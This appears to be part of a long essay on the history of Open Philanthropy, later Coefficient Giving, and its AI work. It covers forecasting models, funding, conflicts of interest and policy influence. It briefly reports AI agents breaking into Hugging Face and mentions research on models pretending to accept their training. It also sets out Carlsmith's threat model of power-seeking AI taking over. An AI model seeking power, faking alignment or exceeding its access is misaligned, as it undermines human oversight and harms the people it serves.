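- In 2023 Davidson estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*.

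### Were the anchors any use?

Roodman reviewed Cotra's draft in April 2020 and mainly criticized its "ecumenical" approach, according to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*. Yudkowsky went much further in a long 2021 essay. He argued that machines and brains use computation so differently that we can learn almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other uses. He also expected new methods that no steady rate of algorithmic progress could represent, and thought transformative AI would arrive sooner than Cotra did.

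A later essay, *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), argues that combining rough guesses works only if every guess has some connection to the truth. Multiplying five such guesses, each wrong by about a factor of two, typically gives an answer wrong by a factor of four or five, because some of the errors cancel. Averaging several guesses that lack this connection does not create it. In the evolution anchor, nematode worms account for more than 90% of the computation, which the essay treats as a sign that the whole procedure had become disconnected from reality.

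Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) answered that the anchors were a tool for informing a view on timelines, and that Cotra had presented them that way. He thought most of Yudkowsky's criticism targeted assumptions she had not made. His reading of her text is fair, though people tend to repeat a forecast's number and date without its caveats.

Later evidence points to a different large mistake, in Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reviewed the model's record in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He found that progress since 2020 had come largely from more computation, as Cotra assumed, and that removing the highest and lowest anchors barely changed the forecast date because they roughly cancelled out. But algorithms had improved by about 200% a year, when she had expected 30%. Alexander also compared growth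 in "effective compute", which counts both the amount of computation and how efficiently developers use it. It grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold that he attributes to Cotra and Davidson, a difference of more than 200-fold after five years.

John Crox (2025), in *The Takeoff Speeds Model Predicts We May Be Entering Crunch Time*, found an even wider gap in Davidson's takeoff model, which assumed 2.5-fold growth a year where Crox found about 12-fold. Correcting this assumption moved the model's date for automating the whole economy from about 2040 to late 2034. Crox also judged that AI systems of 2024 could already do 1% to 10% of AI research tasks, which implied that full automation needed much less computation than Davidson had thought. Together, the two changes moved the date to around 2030.

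Cotra wrote that of the model's four main parts, she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress. Muehlhauser had asked for this kind of disclosure, and it let others find the weak estimate and replace it. But it did little for anyone who relied on the original forecast date. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety group, pointed out that Cotra had entered rates such as algorithmic progress as single values when she should have used ranges, which made the forecast look more certain than it was.

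Yudkowsky was right that the date was too late, although he offered few dates of his own. It is less clear whether he was right about the reason. Alexander sees no new paradigm so far. According to the 2026 reply to Alexander, models that spend longer computing each answer, which became common from 2024, are exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky meant.

### The chance of a takeover

Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* estimated the chance that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain by having power over people. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no risk of being switched off, so a system whose goals differ slightly from what its designers intended may have a reason to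 seek power.

He divided the argument into six premises. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that do not seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
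| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Yudkowsky calls the danger in this kind of calculation the "multiple-stage fallacy". People hesitate to give any step a probability close to 100%, so adding steps lowers the total regardless of the true probability. Ten steps at 80% each give a total of 11%. People also forget to imagine a world where the earlier steps have already happened, which should often make the later ones seem more likely. A single chain also leaves out other ways to reach the same outcome.

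The objection is a good warning, but it does not show that 5% is too low. Carlsmith used only six premises, stated each one conditionally and gave two of them at least 80%. The third and fifth premises account for most of the reduction, and anyone who finds the total too low can dispute those directly. Raising both from 40% to 60% brings the total to about 12%. Soares, reviewing the report, put the total above 75%, while some other reviewers put it well below 1%. They were multiplying probabilities for the same six premises, so their disagreement was about how hard it is to control AI. The point about other routes is valid, because the figure covers only one kind of AI catastrophe.

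In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Shorter timelines alone could not explain the increase, because even if the first premise, on timelines, were certain, his earlier probabilities for the other five would multiply to only about 8%. If he used the same six premises, he must also have become more pessimistic about at least one later step.

### Twelve ideas for American policy

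In 2016 Karnofsky feared that early regulation would slow useful work or drive it underground or abroad. As late as 2021, Muehlhauser wrote that it was hard to know which policy goals would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome. In April 2023 he published *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy*, which fall into roughly three groups.

Three of Muehlhauser's proposals concern hardware. He wanted the most advanced chips to have security features that would let governments check how people used them. He also wanted the government to track those chips, license large clusters of them, and be able to shut down a cluster or training run quickly. Chips are a convenient place to intervene because training a leading model takes thousands of them, while a finished model is a file that anyone can copy.

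Four of the proposals concern the models themselves: export controls on the most capable ones, licences to develop them, security rules to prevent their theft, and compulsory testing with independent auditors.

The other five are milder. The government would fund research on alignment and model testing, and separately on defensive computer security. It would let companies cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law, require them to report certain accidents, and clarify when developers are liable for harm.

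Muehlhauser still thought that the United States regulates too much in general. He made an exception for AI because about half of the researchers who responded to a survey saw a real chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The 2016 worry still applied, since a licence can also drive work abroad, but he now weighed a greater danger against it.

Several of these ideas had American counterparts by 2026, though Muehlhauser may not have inspired them. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) treated the government's approach as licensing in practice. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026), Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval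 before an advanced model's release. The draft SAFE AI Act, which like the MONITOR Act is not law, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some harms to third parties.

### The forecasts in December 2026

Transformative AI in Cotra's sense, with economic growth ten times faster, has not arrived, so nobody can yet score the long-range forecasts. Results from shorter-range forecasts suggest that even the revised dates were too cautious. In January 2026 Cotra published predictions for the end of the year on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Her median forecast for Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, was 169, and Epoch AI (November 2026) reported a score of 174 in *The Epoch Brief*. She also doubted that AI could write from scratch a paper good enough for a top mathematics journal. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing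 conjecture, open since 1991, as OpenAI (October 2026) announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

By March she had published *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January she had predicted that by December the best system would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. In February a new model reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, and she raised her guess for December to more than 100 hours. She still saw a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of the year, meaning that a leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. Full automation still looked distant in the summer. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's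 AI research and development in August, under human supervision.

Forecasters elsewhere also shortened their timelines. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). But 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* discusses AI's continuing difficulty in running a business and gives four reasons why long timelines remain possible.

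In his *2025 Letter from the CEO*, published in March 2026, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that he was struck by how much more accurate people with short AI timelines had been than he had. Each year he had told himself that progress might well continue, but had half expected it to slow. He now saw continued fast progress as the default, though he noted that this kind of extrapolation can also drive bubbles. Coefficient Giving still spread its AI grants across many possible futures, but Claire Zabel was building a team to prepare in case little time remained.

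Cotra, Carlsmith and Davidson, who wrote the best-known reports, all left in 2025. Cotra went to METR, which measures AI capabilities, Carlsmith to Anthropic, and Davidson to Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Berger was sad to lose them but thought it a good sign that other organisations could now support such work. He also felt a growing need for researchers who could turn research into grants, because a good theoretical paper on using AI for safety research still needs much more work before it becomes a funding plan.

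## Spending, a new name and the dispute over a dominant funder, 2021 to 2026

### Two calls for research proposals

Shorter timelines gave Open Philanthropy a reason to spend faster on AI safety, but for years it lacked people to fund and a clear idea of what to pay them for. Two requests for proposals, open calls describing the work a funder wants, show how its view of the problem changed.

The first, in October 2021, sought alignment research on deep learning systems in four areas: measuring and forecasting risks, improving the human feedback used to train models, working out what happens inside a model (interpretability), and making models truthful. Applicants could ask for up to $1 million over as much as two years.

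The second, in February 2025, listed 21 areas. Some concerned behaviour that researchers could hardly have studied in the models of 2021, such as a model only pretending to accept its training. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million in five months, and more if the applications were good enough. Applicants began by sending 300 words, so they lost little time if Open Philanthropy rejected their idea.

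Berger explained the change in Coefficient Giving's annual letter of March 2026. He wrote that more capable models had made safety experiments easier, and that by early 2025 the field lacked money and people more than it lacked useful lines of research. Staff also changed how they approved grants under the second call to move faster.

Technical safety giving more than tripled in 2025, from $46 million to $157 million across over 200 grants. Some of the increase made up for a slow start, which Berger had admitted a year earlier. Giving to all causes grew by more than half, to over $1 billion, so technical safety still received less than 16% of the total. That share excludes giving to AI policy and capacity building.

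### MATS and the supply of researchers

Capacity building means bringing people into a field and training them, as the AI Fellowship did for doctoral students. Berger's main example is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars). In 2019 it was a side project of students linked to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, who wanted a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. Open Philanthropy gave it $250,000. The first cohort had five fellows, and MATS had no permanent full-time staff.

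By March 2026 MATS was running several cohorts a year, each with around 100 scholars, and employed a few dozen people full time. It reported that more than 80% of its alumni worked full time in AI safety and security. But MATS accepts only 4% to 7% of applicants, and many of the people it picks would probably have entered the field anyway. Berger disclosed in a footnote that his wife had joined MATS as a research manager in December 2025.

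MATS alumni make up a meaningful share of the safety staff at some of the biggest AI companies and at government institutes. Anyone who thinks safety teams make those companies less dangerous will count this as a success. Critics of the OpenAI grant would see the same problem here, because charitable money is helping to staff the companies that create the risk. The companies also compete with Coefficient Giving for recruits, some of whom could earn millions of dollars a year there. Berger was considering higher pay in response, though he did not plan to match the companies.

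### Larger bets in 2026

In the same letter, Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026. Helping to start new organisations takes far more staff time per dollar at first than enlarging old grants, but he thought it could produce better results later.

Four months later Coefficient Giving granted $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit that had launched in June. According to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026), Berger called it Coefficient Giving's biggest technical safety grant yet. The grant exceeded the funder's total spending on technical safety in 2025.

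Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the money into a base of $108 million and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution wants to use AI to speed up alignment theory, along with rigorous experiments. It argues that the best models can now make real theoretical progress, and that theory offers more ways to check whether a result is true than raising a score in an experiment does. If it cannot find methods that justify high confidence, it hopes at least to learn why alignment is hard.

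Ten years earlier, Open Philanthropy had given MIRI $500,000 after an elaborate review of its theoretical work. Resolution received 320 times as much, six weeks after the first conversation. AI's recent results in mathematics make the bet on theory more reasonable than it was in 2016, and Coefficient Giving can withhold almost a third of the money if hiring goes badly or the computing isn't needed. Six weeks is still very little time to judge a new organisation, even for a funder that expects most of its bets to fail.

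Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* extends the search for new organisations with a call for founders willing to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". People who can judge such proposals are scarce too. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from one of Coefficient Giving's AI teams, estimates that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million.

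Coefficient Giving also hired Caleb Watney from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, as its first managing director of public policy. He leads its American AI policy work, government relations and Abundance & Growth Fund, which backs economic growth and scientific progress.

By September 2026, Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion that year (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). It had committed $1 billion for 2026 to the global health programmes that GiveWell recommends. In November it promised them another $3.5 billion for the next two years (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). Coefficient Giving therefore still budgets according to worldview diversification, even though its annual letter is mostly about AI.

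### Two changes of name

In October 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed its AI programme from "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI", mainly for reputational reasons. Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) explains that some people had taken the old name to mean that the organisation opposed AI, or technology in general. Staff also thought that some of the best opportunities might lie in securing AI's benefits, though they were still working out what this meant in practice. Most of the money would still go towards preventing catastrophes, and staff would choose grants in the same way.

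The change to Coefficient Giving a month later was more substantial. A coefficient multiplies the quantity next to it, and the organisation wanted to do the same for other people's donations. It turned its programme areas into funds that pool money from several donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It also offers lists of vetted grants to donors who prefer to choose for themselves, and one private donor already chooses AI safety grants this way, according to Coefficient Giving's *Custom grant portfolios*.

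In arguing for the change, Berger said that three-quarters of the wealthiest American billionaires had given away less than 5% of their wealth. Many donors told staff they held back because they weren't confident of finding outstanding opportunities. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $100 million in 2024 and over $200 million in 2025. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre for research on philanthropy, that more donors were joining all the time. Good Ventures still supplied about four-fifths of the money in 2025.

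### Dependence on one funder

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated in December 2024 that Good Ventures supplied more than half of all philanthropic funding for AI safety through Open Philanthropy. He left out spending by governments and AI companies, so the organisation's share of all safety funding is smaller. Todd's figure is still the relevant one for independent groups that need donations.

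Other funders include the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose Alignment Project has brought together £27 million for research, with partners including Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. That is about a quarter of what Coefficient Giving spent on technical safety in 2025 alone. Established groups can also spread their risk across several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving among the research group's main supporters. Resolution, by contrast, has started with Coefficient Giving as its only funder and hopes to attract others once it has results.

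Good Ventures demonstrated the danger on a small scale in 2024, when it announced that it would leave a handful of areas, together less than 5% of its annual giving, and would not enter new ones by default. Todd's list of the work affected included research on whether digital minds could suffer, many right-leaning think tanks, and the rationality community, from which many early advocates of AI safety came. Some of the groups had no comparable funder to turn to.

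Moskovitz defended the decision by saying that unusual causes used up energy, attention and political influence, and that he had less of these than money. This seems reasonable, since donors are entitled to choose what they defend in public. But Open Philanthropy had promised in 2016 not to avoid controversy, and the episode showed that its main donor could limit that promise.

More donors would make another withdrawal less damaging, but could also make the organisation more timid. Berger expects growth to bring pressure towards caution and wants to keep making bets that look weird. Pooled funds also don't help groups that the staff have rejected, because the same staff choose the grants however many donors contribute. Custom portfolios help more because a donor can disagree with the staff, though Coefficient Giving still draws up the list.

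Grantees may also be reluctant to criticise a funder they cannot replace. Hoffman had worried in 2017 that donors would mistake the silence of Open Philanthropy's grantees for agreement. This reluctance is hard to measure, because the people most affected have the most reason to keep quiet. But Todd published his complaints about gaps in the funding even though Open Philanthropy was a major supporter of 80,000 Hours. The magazine Asterisk, which Coefficient Giving funds, invited a prominent critic of large foundations to debate Berger in July 2026, and disclosed the funding when it printed the exchange. Well-known writers and magazines are better able to take this risk than a three-person research group waiting for a grant renewal.

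Berger has described a related trap, in which a funder decides it has all the answers and treats grantees almost as subcontractors. He wants staff to take more responsibility for whole problems while still deferring to grantees who know more. This may be hard when a single new employee directs $100 million.

### Ties to Anthropic

Dario Amodei, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers in 2016, is now Anthropic's chief executive, and his sister Daniela is its president. Her husband, Karnofsky, joined the company in 2025, as did Carlsmith. Moskovitz was an early investor. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), a spokesperson said that Moskovitz and Tuna had moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally.

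The transfer removes the basis for the simplest accusation, that the couple could get richer by funding policies that favour Anthropic. But they would still have a reason to want the shares to rise if the nonprofit supports causes they care about, and the spokesperson did not name it.

In October 2026, Coefficient Giving adopted a clearer rule for its own investments. It sometimes invests in companies that do safety work and can end up with shares in them. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains that the foundation, which distributes bed nets, will receive those shares immediately. By default, neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures will keep a financial interest in the companies, which is meant to keep Coefficient Giving's AI policy work independent.

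The rule still leaves Coefficient Giving some financial incentive, because it has supported the malaria charity for 15 years and a large gain in the shares could pay for nets it would otherwise have bought. That incentive is much weaker than owning the shares would create, however, and the recipient is public. The rule covers only equity from Coefficient Giving's investments, so it does not settle what happens to the founders' older stake in Anthropic.

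Berger told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He said his organisation had less personal stake in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI than the companies did, and shared notes with the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Coefficient Giving has also paid for work that bears directly on OpenAI, through a $36 million grant in November 2025 to Redwood Research, a safety group it helped to start. The following summer, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An equally thorough investigation of Anthropic by a Coefficient Giving grantee would be better evidence of the funder's independence from Anthropic.

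### Influence over policy

In October 2023 *Politico* reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy had funded, was paying the salaries of AI staff in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics said that a billionaire's money was pushing policymakers in Washington to focus on speculative dangers, and perhaps to adopt rules that would suit the leading AI companies.

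Berger sees the movement of people into government as a benefit. He told Smith that governments had struggled to keep specialists, and that philanthropy could build expertise before governments were ready to regulate. Regulators might later hire the people it had trained. Both descriptions cover much the same activity, so the disagreement is about whether a private donor should do it.

Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist who once sat on GiveWell's board, made the general case against Berger in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*. He defined large-scale philanthropy as the use of private assets for public influence, and thought it deserved the same scrutiny as any other power in a democracy because taxpayers subsidise it and voters can't remove the donor. He would accept foundations that pay for long experiments and then ask the public, usually through a legislature,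 to adopt the ones that work. He thought the danger grew as donors tried to change policy directly.

Berger answered that a large gift is the same kind of act as a small one, since both express someone's idea of a better world, and that asking donors to justify everything publicly leaves individuals too little freedom. He also pointed out that children who need a malaria vaccine and farm animals can't vote in U.S. elections. Reich replied that a right to express moral convictions does not create a right to tax subsidies for doing so.

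The argument about missing voters is strong for malaria and weaker for American AI law, which mostly governs people who can vote. Coefficient Giving makes a better argument in its renaming announcement. An AI company gains from moving fast while others bear much of the risk, so the market will underfund safety. But this only shows that somebody should fund the work, not that the funder's preferred rules deserve special authority. Reich's standard seems fair here. Think tanks can use Coefficient Giving's money to propose a licensing law if they disclose the funding and elected representatives decide. Paying for the staff who advise those representatives is harder to defend, because it influences the people who are supposed to judge the proposal.

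### Money from AI companies

The problem of a single dominant funder may soon change. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If donors spent 10% of that a year, they would give $37 billion, which Berger rounds to about $40 billion, or four to five times the Gates Foundation's annual spending. The figure covers giving to all causes, and it would increase American charitable giving by less than 10%.

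The estimate depends heavily on how fast people give. Reich noted that wealthy Americans have tended to give around 1% or 1.5% a year, and that private foundations have to pay out only 5%. On assets of $400 billion, 5% would yield $20 billion a year and 1.5% only $6 billion. Newly rich employees can also take a tax deduction for putting money into a donor-advised fund, then wait years before making grants from it. Berger worried less about this because he believed such funds pay out around 20% a year on average. He also thought people who expect AI to transform the world soon might give faster than earlier donors, but he considered the range of outcomes very wide.

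Anthropic listed on 19 November at a value of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at that price, though many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The result could be thousands of separate donors. Berger expects well under half of the new money to follow advice from organisations like his, partly because the OpenAI Foundation holds roughly half of it and will make its own decisions. That would help groups that Coefficient Giving has turned down, because they would have other funders to approach.

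But the new donors will have their own ties to the companies. Stan (2026) argued in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI was "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". One worry is that donors who hold shares may not want to fund research that could lower the shares' value. A separate worry is that funding will collapse if share prices do, whatever the donors want.

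Selling the shares removes most of the first worry. A former employee who has sold everything can pay for an investigation of Anthropic without losing money, although loyalty and friendships may remain. The worry persists with funds that the companies control. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares, subject to stockholders' approval, to a fund that the company wholly owns. Anthropic has ruled out using that equity for lobbying or political giving. The fund may do a great deal of good, but a group that investigates Anthropic could hardly rely on it and remain independent. The same is true of a group that investigates OpenAI and relies on the OpenAI Foundation.

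The second worry affects older funders as well. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. He suspected that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, the investor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, were heavily exposed to AI too. So a research group with five funders could lose most of its income at once. One commenter put the chance of such a crash at 10% or more. Another thought it might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less if AI had stalled.

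That is true if the crash comes because the technology disappoints, but not if shares fall after a serious accident, when the systems would be as capable as before and independent investigators would be needed most. Donors would still have any money they had already moved into cash or investments unrelated to AI.
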